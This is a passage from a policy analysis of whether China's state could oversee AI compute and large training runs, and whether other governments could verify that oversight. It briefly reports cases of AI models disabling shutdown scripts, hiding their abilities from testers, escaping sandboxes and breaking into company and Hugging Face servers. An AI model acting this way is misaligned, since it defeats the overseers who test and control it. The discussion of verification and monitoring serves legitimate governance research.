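The local departments that organise energy inspections belong to governments that want data centres, because a new site brings investment, raises economic output and can attract subsidies from higher levels of government. Hanso cites reporting that local officials manipulated the system to obtain such subsidies, while struggling property investors put their money into data centres. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that some local governments had built data centres without a clear plan for using the machines.

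Many of the resulting data centres stood idle. In mid-2025 Tom's Hardware, summarising a Reuters investigation, described data centres running at 20–30% of capacity because the government customers their builders had counted on never came. Sites in western China often ended up storing data, which earned the programme the nickname "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Hanso describes jobs that needed GPUs reaching centres that had only CPUs. This helps explain how China could have idle data centres while its leading AI companies were short of chips.

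Local plans have been extravagant too. Zhongwei aimed for 800 EFLOPS by 2027, a target that Hanso considered unfeasible. To reach it, the city would have to nearly triple its September 2026 capacity in just over a year.

The NDRC responded by reviewing the whole sector. It banned small computing centres funded by local authorities and examined other projects more thoroughly, asking for signed customers and a minimum level of use. Investors and governments scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The lack of customers may have ended as many of these projects as the NDRC did, since half-empty data centres lose money.

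Energy inspections could help expose idle sites. MIIT's form counts a rack as in use only if its equipment is installed, switched on and running, and inspectors can check a site's claim against its electricity meters. An 800-rack site at full power would use about 17.5 gigawatt-hours a year for computing. If it reported that every rack was in use but consumed only 4 gigawatt-hours, the discrepancy would warrant investigation. Local officials decide whether to investigate, and they may have promised their superiors that the site would succeed.

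With mining, Beijing dealt with this conflict by judging local governments partly on whether they blocked new mines. For AI computing, the targets mostly reward local governments for building more. An official who delayed a large cluster over a safety concern would hurt local growth figures, and would probably get no credit even if the delay prevented an accident.

### Unofficial chip imports

Chinese customs officers can stop AI chips when their superiors want them to. Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved their import. The owner of those chips was asking for permission, but smugglers bring chips in without it, and by late 2026 they had supplied Chinese companies with the equivalent of perhaps a million H100s.

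The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs had sent teams to major ports to inspect chip shipments. They started with Nvidia chips that Beijing had told companies to stop ordering, and later widened the checks to other advanced chips, including those smuggled past American export controls. The checks may have slowed the trade, but the estimates for 2026 suggest it continued.

It is unclear whether the authorities have punished any buyers of smuggled chips. Dealers can sell these chips legally inside China, and public tenders have described data centres planned around restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests that the buyers did not expect to be punished. In November 2025, Beijing issued guidance telling state-funded projects to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, but this applied whether or not the chips had been smuggled.

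Beijing has good reason to be lenient about smuggled chips. They compete with Huawei's, but they also let Chinese developers train better models while domestic chips are scarce. A safety rule that depended on knowing where every chip was would need much stricter enforcement, and officials would have to start by asking companies about hardware those companies have had little reason to declare so far.

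### Military and security users

Military computing is probably outside most of this oversight. China's Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and CAC's rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public. An army laboratory that trained a model for its own use would therefore have no reason to file it with CAC. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems.

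It is less clear whether military data centres have to appear in MIIT's register. Even if they did, the ministry would be in a weak position to demand their training records. Hanso mentions joint military operations among the tasks that East Data West Computing might support. None of the facilities on Shanghai's 2026 inspection lists has a name that identifies it as military or police, but such users could rent space in a commercial building. An energy inspector could then check the building's meters without learning anything about the tenant.

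The Communist Party's leaders control the armed forces as well as the ministries, so they could limit the military's AI training runs, but only through the military's own chain of command. A civilian regulator that found a suspicious cluster and learned that it belonged to the military would most likely have to end its investigation.

### Which rules hold

Chinese authorities are most effective at preventing new construction. A large site needs land, a grid connection and usually a loan, and officials have influence over all three. They used this influence to block new mines and to halt the northwestern data centre that was going to use Nvidia chips. They can also close large existing sites, at least for a while, if Beijing makes it a priority and local officials know their careers depend on it.

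Chinese authorities are much worse at enforcing a ban when the activity is profitable, easy to divide into small operations and no longer a top priority. Cryptocurrency mining returned under those conditions, and smuggled chips kept arriving. Reporting rules are partly effective. Companies generally submit their forms, but the officials who receive them have few ways to check the answers and sometimes prefer not to.

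Chinese authorities have the least experience enforcing rules about how people may use legal computers. The ban on cryptocurrency mining was similar to such a rule, but inspectors only had to recognise a mining machine. Requiring approval before anyone builds a cluster of 29,000 chips would suit the state's strengths, but limiting what the owner later trains on it would require people who can read a training log. The energy inspectors who now visit these sites check electricity use.

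## Would Beijing use its control for safety?

Chinese officials seek control over AI for at least four reasons. They want to keep forbidden material from the public and protect the Communist Party's rule, to help the industry grow, and to protect the country from foreign pressure, spying and sabotage. Some also want to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may be referring to censorship, national defence or preventing catastrophe.

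### What compute policy is for

| Purpose | How control of compute could serve it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Content and political security | Cut off services that spread forbidden material | None specific to compute; CAC relies on filings |
| Industrial growth | Find idle chips and rent them out cheaply | The national computing network |
| National security | Replace foreign chips that might leak data or stop arriving | The ban on foreign chips at state-funded sites |
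| Preventing catastrophe | Find and pause a dangerous training run | None published |

Most official texts on compute are about growth. In June 2026 MIIT issued guidelines with 17 tasks for AI and communications networks, including faster trunk lines between the computing hubs and better access to computing within cities. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) expected the guidelines to make training and inference cheaper. A month earlier, the newspaper reported that China had 42 clusters of about 10,000 AI chips each. A safety regulator would also want that count, because it suggests that few sites come near the scale of frontier training.

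The revised Cybersecurity Law takes a similar approach. According to Concordia AI, its article on AI commits the state to improving risk monitoring and to supporting the supply of data and compute, but it does not connect the two commitments.

National security is the other stated purpose. It explains the approved chip lists and is the main subject of the passage on compute in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The *Framework* warns that flaws or back doors in chips and scheduling platforms could let attackers steal a model's weights, or hijack or interrupt a training job. It adds that security problems could spread between sites that pool their computing, which is a risk of the national computing network itself. It also accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off supplies.

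Some of this would help prevent catastrophes, since a thief who copied a dangerous model's weights could remove its safeguards. But TC260 is worried here about what outsiders might do to Chinese compute, and it does not discuss using control of compute to restrain a Chinese developer.

### Safety moves up the agenda

The Communist Party's leaders called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024. Official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, classed AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *AI Safety in China* reported in its nineteenth issue that government plans for public safety and emergencies also mentioned AI by early 2025.

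TC260 published the first version of its framework in 2024 and has revised it every year since. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that TC260 recognised two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, by helping people build weapons of mass destruction and by escaping its creators' control.

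Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that humans might be unable to predict or control how fast and in what direction it develops. The framework cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems, and it calls for "timely measures" against threats to human survival.

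This differs greatly from a list of banned political topics. But the drafters also call innovation the "first priority", and they propose to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely. They do not name training compute as a criterion, so their proposal gives regulators no reason to adopt a compute threshold.

Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that it was a yardstick regulators could use to judge companies. Regulators may not yet be able to measure much with it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safeguards and of hidden back doors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

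### The plans of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, announced that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. He also promised safety standards and ethical rules covering "the entire life cycle" of AI. Reports by Bloomberg and others described a plan to legislate on data, compute and algorithms, which appears to be the missing legal basis for overseeing training runs.

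Wang's own words, which National Business Daily (2026) published at length, are less promising. He spoke of laws to *baozhang* (guarantee or safeguard) data, compute and algorithms, but for important uses of AI he used *guifan* (regulate). The natural reading is that the compute law would secure the supply of compute, and the rules would apply to how AI is used. Phoenix, a Chinese news site that summarised Bloomberg's report, also took him to mean support for compute.

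The first related draft fits that reading. On 26 November the NDA published proposals on data for AI. The twelve measures include clarifying data ownership and encouraging companies to pay for data. The draft would also require a mechanism to control risks in what AI companies' models produce, but the aim stated in its title is "empowering" AI innovation, Xinhua reported. A compute law from the same planners would probably have similar priorities.

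The life-cycle standards could matter more. Wang said safety should be part of research and development as well as use, and that the government would push developers to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. If the law required this disclosure and reporting before a model's launch, officials would start to hear about dangerous behaviour during training, which the current filing rules do not require developers to report.

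Wang also promised companies transition periods, help with compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which they can try new products under supervision with more room for error. These promises are unsurprising, since his department exists to promote new industries.

Wang gave no timetable beyond the five-year plan that runs to 2030. In March the justice minister had said the government would speed up its study of AI legislation this year, according to Caixin's report on Wang's announcement. In July an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up the AI law and compared AI to a fine horse that should run "both fast and steadily", according to the technology site TMTPost. By early November China still had no unified AI law. Officials had promised to move faster three times in eight months, and a law before 2028 looks possible but far from certain.

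### What companies have done

Chinese AI companies have recently gone further than the law requires. Around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on "systemic risk" that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

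It is hard to tell who DeepSeek was trying to satisfy. The company is now partly state-owned, so the policy may reflect what officials want. But "systemic risk" is also the EU's term, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists nearly the same four dangers, so DeepSeek may simply have been trying to satisfy European regulators.

MiniMax took a more concrete step with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, by strengthening its own systems and leaving some of the model's abilities out of the public release. During testing and training, the company had found that M4 could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. M4 could also combine software flaws to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack MiniMax's systems. Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly introduced restrictions too.

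MiniMax's case is the best evidence so far that a leading Chinese developer will withhold a model's abilities because they are dangerous. It also shows why filings come too late, since the model was attacking the company's systems before the public could use it. MiniMax plans to offer the withheld abilities to a limited set of approved research institutions, all in China. That may be a sensible precaution, but it would also keep a valuable hacking tool from foreign users. A model of that size would need an export licence under the draft rule.

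These policies build on earlier pledges. Seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments by early 2025, and a framework launched that July added frontier risks. The technology site ITHome reported that a research academy under MIIT promised to support the framework through disclosure and testing. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a stricter framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. None of these documents lets a regulator stop a company that abandons its commitments.

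### What visitors heard in Shanghai

The strongest contrary evidence comes from conversations at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) disagree about how much has changed.

Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and almost none to loss of control among the leading companies, which treated safety as compliance with government rules they already found burdensome. Several people told him that a chip shortage makes this worse, because a company with too little compute will cut its testing first. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that want Washington to lift its export controls.

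Paul Triolo left the same conference with a much more favourable view. He called Xi's remarks on AI safety "groundbreaking" and described a growing network of laboratories and institutes that can test advanced models. The two men seem to have spent their time with different people. Triolo writes mostly about safety researchers, who have good reason to think their field is advancing, while Graylin writes about the regulators and companies that would have to act on the research.

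Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable Chinese institution for testing frontier models, but even he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. The lab also develops its own models, so competitors might object to letting it inspect theirs. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has existed only since February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

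Not all Chinese experts regard loss of control as urgent. Issue 24 of *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Local leaders have even less reason to worry about it because, according to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability.

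Graylin's conversations predate Framework 3.0, the NDRC's announcement and DeepSeek's policy, so officials may be more concerned now than they were then. Those later steps changed what officials and companies say they will do, but they gave no agency new power over training.

### Would officials act quickly once convinced?

Even so, an optimist could expect Beijing to move fast when it sees a real danger. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the Asia Society collection, comes close to this view. She says that since 2023 the central government has told regulators to spot emerging risks, issue timely and narrow bans, and avoid discouraging good-faith innovation.

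The campaign against technology companies that began in 2020 shows how fast the state can act. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in history. By August 2021 they had also fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. They did so despite enormous losses for investors and without waiting for a comprehensive law on internet platforms. The lack of an AI law would probably not stop officials from halting a company's training run now.

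The same campaign gives much less reason to think that evidence of harm is what convinces officials to act. Ant's lending and Alibaba's market power had grown for years while regulators mostly tolerated them. Officials halted Ant's listing ten days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, and they acted against Didi after it listed in New York. Political defiance seems to have affected the timing at least as much as any new evidence of harm. Officials eased off from 2022 as the economy weakened.

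Starting slowly did limited damage in those cases, because regulators could still fine a monopolist years later. But they could not recall a model's weights after publication, and they might have only weeks to act between a developer discovering a dangerous ability and releasing the model. To act that quickly, a senior official would have to hear from someone with technical knowledge in time. At present the warning would most likely have to come from the developer, which has the most to lose from a pause.

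Foreign accidents may help persuade officials to use their control for safety. Phoenix linked the timing of the November plan to American incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. But such incidents can also give a government that promotes open models a reason to keep releasing them. According to the portal Sina, Wang Ruomeng pointed out that a Chinese model had helped handle an international security incident. He was probably referring to the Hugging Face case, in which the defenders used a Chinese model after an American one had refused to help.

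### Would competition with the United States stop them?

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China narrowed its generative AI rules to public services and exempted research and development. Jeremy Daum, who runs the blog China Law Translate, said the change might show that Beijing "subscribes to the idea of an AI race", as Teng (2023) reported in Hong Kong Free Press. The change is a good test of whether Beijing would use its control for safety, because officials already had a stricter draft and weakened it within months.

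Loke disagrees with the premise, arguing that Beijing's support for open models amounts to rejecting the arms-race view, in which a lead of a few months decides the outcome. A government that rejected that view could accept pausing a dangerous project for a few months. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2026 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to Ma.

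Beijing has sometimes slowed its own AI developers on purpose, as it reportedly did by holding up imports of Nvidia's H200s, so officials don't simply maximise short-term AI progress. But they accepted the delay to help Chinese chipmakers, whose growth they expect to strengthen the country later. They are not known to have given up a comparable amount of compute for safety alone.

Competition will therefore hinder some safety measures much more than others. Officials could restrict the release of a model that is good at hacking or could help build biological weapons, and protect a national advantage at the same time. A March 2026 report by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy discusses how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse advanced AI, a danger that fits the state's existing ideas of public security. Pausing a promising training run at Alibaba because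 the model had deceived its testers would be far harder, since the pause would set back China's own AI development and many officials would still consider the danger speculative.

### Would control mainly strengthen the state over its citizens?

Sastry and colleagues raised this worry about compute governance in general, and both Graylin's account of what "safety" means to Chinese regulators and the technology campaign give it some support. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese company and a seat on its board. Officials had presented the campaign as a defence of consumers and fair competition, but it also gave the state a say in a company that decides what hundreds of millions of people watch.

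Citizens did gain some privacy protection during the campaign. China passed its Personal Information Protection Law, and Didi later paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan, partly for collecting users' data illegally. These protections work much better against companies than against the state.

Control of compute would add fairly little to censorship, because CAC can already suspend a chatbot without knowing where its chips are. The police could also rent computing for surveillance from a state carrier without any power over private clusters. The new danger would come from detailed records of small customers, like those Xiamen's platform collects. Officials could use them to find a publisher or research group that had rented eight chips to run an uncensored model.

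Frontier safety does not require records on customers who rent as few as eight chips. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP would apply only to a few large companies, which the state already watches closely. If Beijing proposed a compute rule in the name of safety, the size of the smallest customer it covered would be a good clue to its purpose.

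## Could other governments rely on Chinese oversight?

Other governments cannot yet rely on Chinese oversight. China sets no limit on training runs that outsiders could check, and its government holds most of the evidence about its compute. Whether this matters depends on outsiders' aims, which may be to deny China compute, to bargain with Beijing over its use, or to check that Beijing is keeping to an agreed limit. A self-sufficient Chinese chip supply would affect each aim differently.

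### Denying, bargaining and checking

Denial would weaken most, because other governments can't withhold chips from a country that makes enough of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, but that they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For now, denial works best against the most advanced projects. Practitioners told Graylin in July that Chinese developers still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad.

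Bargaining would still be possible, but Washington would have to offer something other than chips. Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for the removal of companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, which would be worth much less to a country with good chip factories of its own. The United States could also offer to restrain its own developers, and the value of that offer doesn't depend on who makes China's chips. Self-sufficiency might make Beijing more willing to accept a mutual limit, because a freeze agreed while China is short of compute would lock in the American lead. So far Beijing has shown little interest in a freeze. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Beijing warned of AI's dangers but rejected American calls to slow down.

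Foreign governments can now learn about Chinese compute from Nvidia's sales figures, TSMC's orders and the operators of data centres in countries such as Malaysia. None of these sources would help them check a model trained in China on Chinese chips. Denying Chinese developers access to foreign compute can therefore make checking harder. If the United States stops a Chinese developer from renting chips in Malaysia, for example, the developer may move its training to China, where no foreign government can ask to see the logs.

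### National rules with international checks

The best-developed proposal for checking comes from Belfield, who wants each state to regulate large training runs at home and an international AI agency to monitor the results.

At home, developers would at first have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they might also have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. Independent testers would examine models during and after training, and regulators could halt a run that broke the rules.

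The international agency would copy the three main tasks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): writing standards, checking that members keep to them and helping members share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to start with easy checks, such as comparing companies' published safety policies with the rules. It would then try monitoring chips remotely and, later, visiting data centres. The IAEA also started small, with its first safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

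For China, the most contentious question would be whether the agency checks regulators or companies. Belfield contrasts his plan with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions. That body would judge whether MIIT and CAC had adequate rules and procedures, so China could pass while a secret cluster was running. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and clusters directly and might inspect them. Other governments would learn far more from this, but Beijing would find it much harder to accept.

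Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* why national enforcement isn't enough. They distinguish writing rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, which they compare to a tax audit. They warn that without verification, people will evade the rules in secret. If China did all three jobs itself, Beijing would be verifying its own compliance whenever it was the suspect.

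### What Chinese records could prove

An international agency could use Chinese records much as nuclear inspectors use accounts of uranium. The sums should balance:

chips made + chips imported − chips exported or scrapped = chips in declared data centres

Factory and customs records would supply the left side of the equation, and MIIT's register and the identity numbers of individual cards would supply the right. Electricity bills would be a further check.

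The accounts would have to be very accurate. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and a developer could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with about 29,000. That is 3.3% of one year's output, so Huawei could equip a secret cluster by slightly overstating how many of its chips were defective. Estimates made from outside China are far too rough to reveal this. The top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei is about 50% above its central estimate, a difference large enough to equip about 15 such clusters.

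The agency would also need to know how many chips China had at the start. Companies already own more than a million Ascend chips and perhaps an equal amount of computing power in smuggled Nvidia chips. Owners of smuggled chips would be especially reluctant to declare them to an agency with American members.

Other governments could not accept the Chinese figures without verification. Much of the data comes from the companies themselves, and officials keep the site-by-site census secret. The main problem, though, is that Beijing has power over everyone who keeps the records. Chinese officials who suspect Huawei of lying can compare its sales with SMIC's wafer counts and the grid company's bills, but this comparison is less useful to a foreign government that suspects Beijing of lying, because Beijing could tell all three companies what to report.

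The records would still be worth having, because officials who wanted to hide a cluster would have to make false figures agree across wafers, finished chips, sales, card numbers and electricity use. They would be more likely to slip up if the agency chose which sites to examine and asked for the original records at short notice. A published national total, by contrast, gives outsiders almost nothing to cross-check.

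### Which checks are ready?

Ansari grades hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspections depend more on political consent than on engineering.

| Means of checking | Readiness | What Chinese-made chips change |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Possible now, using existing records | Outsiders have no foreign chipmaker's sales figures to compare |
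| Satellite images and power data | Usable now to find large sites; near-term for identifying AI work | Less efficient chips make sites easier to see, but estimates of their computing are rougher |
| Inspections | Technically possible now; no known agreement allows them | Inspectors need help from Chinese chipmakers, and perhaps access to their factories |
| Reports signed by the chips | Needs research | Chinese companies control the keys and the hardware |

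#### Declarations

China could quickly declare its large clusters and their owners by using MIIT's register and cloud companies' billing records. Ansari points out that these records don't cover chips on a company's own premises or combine a customer's use of several providers. Other governments couldn't prove their own figures either, since they have also relied on what companies report.

Even an unverified declaration of China's large clusters would be useful, because other countries could try to disprove it. If they found a large cluster that China had not declared, they would have evidence of a violation without needing to know what the cluster was computing.

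#### Satellites and electricity

Foreign governments can photograph data centres, substations and cooling equipment without China's permission, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site. Frontier training has also become much easier to spot because it uses far more electricity. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022. The 29,000-chip run would use about 270 times as much per day.

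After finding a data center, other governments would still have to determine whether it was being used to train AI. China's registered racks have enough electrical capacity for about 900 40-megawatt clusters, and most of that capacity probably serves ordinary computing. Electricity readings would help distinguish AI training from other work, but outsiders would need Chinese grid companies to supply them. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring produces false detections of AI training.

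Analysts can roughly estimate training compute from electricity use if they know how efficient the chips are. Nvidia's chips are sold around the world, so anyone can measure their efficiency. For a new Huawei chip, foreigners might have to rely on the maker's figures. If the chip were twice as efficient as they believed, their estimate would be half the actual training compute.

#### Inspections

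Inspectors inside a data centre could count cards, compare their identity numbers with the declaration, read meters and ask for training logs. Belfield also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

Inspectors could test a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If somebody had tampered with 1% of the chips at a large site, testing 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip (1 − 0.99^300). But inspectors can't sample chips at a site they don't know about.

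Inspectors might also have to visit the factory to be confident that a Chinese chip matched its published design, and this would be the hardest visit to arrange. The United States restricts SMIC's access to equipment, so Beijing could reasonably suspect an American inspector of looking for ways to tighten the controls. Experts from countries outside the rivalry might be more acceptable. Belfield recognises the risk of leaks and suggests pilot projects to develop safer procedures. Beijing would presumably also demand equal access to American data centres, which their owners would resist.

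#### Reports signed by the chips

Attestation would let a chip provide information about itself without an inspector present. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity, its software or the number of operations it has performed. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The chipmaker usually certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

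Ansari compares three designs for counting operations inside a chip. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking a licence. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in or out. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, but it is the easiest to defeat because the chip's control software can access them.

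Huawei would normally certify the keys that Ascend chips use to sign their reports. If Beijing ordered Huawei to certify a key that was not locked inside a real chip, an ordinary computer could use it to sign false reports, and the signatures would look valid. Huawei could also change what genuine chips report by updating their software. China faces the same problem with Nvidia chips. Beijing already worries about hidden functions in American chips and would hardly trust a meter whose keys an American company controlled.

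Two rival governments could reduce this problem by designing the system together. Each chip could generate its own key while inspectors from both sides watched, so that no company kept a copy. For the guarantee processor, Ansari cites a recommendation to use open-source security designs, which both governments could examine. Inspectors could then take apart randomly chosen chips to check whether the factory had followed the design.

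Ansari thinks such a system should aim to make tampering detectable, as the IAEA does, and need not make it impossible. Even that would take years, and it would not cover the Ascend chips already in use.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. They have not announced any limit on compute.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold new AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and promised another round of talks in November (Chinese version in Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree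 to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (玉渊谭天, 2026) described three likely topics for the China-US AI dialogue in November. Negotiators could define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. They could also give China and other countries a larger part in the discussion. The article did not mention compute limits, inspections or verifying training runs.

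Bessent similarly expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

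After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, since counting chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. On civilian rules, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

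By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the separate November dialogue had taken place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Chinese officials do not seem to have said publicly whether they would accept foreign inspections of data centres or monitoring of Chinese chips. The closest sign of openness is that several of Graylin's contacts supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA. But they were talking about testing models, which Chinese laboratories could do without giving foreigners access to a cluster. Graylin's contacts also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

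Graylin recommends small steps that do not require trust, such as a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. He cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced the risk of collisions while remaining adversaries. These steps would work equally well with Chinese or American chips, but they would not reveal an undeclared training run.

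The talks may also make Beijing cautious about what it shares. Chow reported that former American officials valued them partly for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### Does a capable regulator make agreement easier?

There is a good argument that capable Chinese oversight would make it easier for other governments to rely on Beijing's commitments. An agreement on training runs would have to bind companies as well as governments. If officials could not find an unreported run at Alibaba, Beijing might break its promise without knowing it. A capable regulator could catch the company and give foreign inspectors proper accounts to check, much as the IAEA relies on national accounts of nuclear material. Beijing would also have less excuse if its own register missed a 40-megawatt cluster, and other governments could reasonably hold it responsible.

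The same powers would also help Beijing cheat. It could set aside part of SMIC's output for a secret project, keep the project's site off the register and tell the grid company to record its electricity use under another name. A weaker government would struggle to keep so many organisations quiet. Military sites already seem to fall outside most civilian oversight, and an employee who exposed one would risk severe punishment.

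Which argument matters more depends on who would want to break the agreement. Beijing would usually have its own reasons to make companies report incidents or follow measures against biological terrorism, so a stronger Chinese regulator would make agreements on these more reliable. But a government that secretly exceeded a cap on training compute could gain an advantage over its rival. To trust such a cap, other countries would need evidence that Beijing could not easily alter, from sources such as satellite images, surprise inspections and jointly designed chips.

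Whether other governments could detect a violation would also depend on the level of the cap. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 1% of China's official AI compute, which could easily go unnoticed in imperfect accounts. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would need the equivalent of 290,000 H100s, a third of Huawei's output for 2026, and about 400 megawatts before cooling. Other governments would be much more likely to notice that, even with the tools they have now. But a cap that high would allow nearly every model that developers are training today, including some that safety researchers already consider dangerous.
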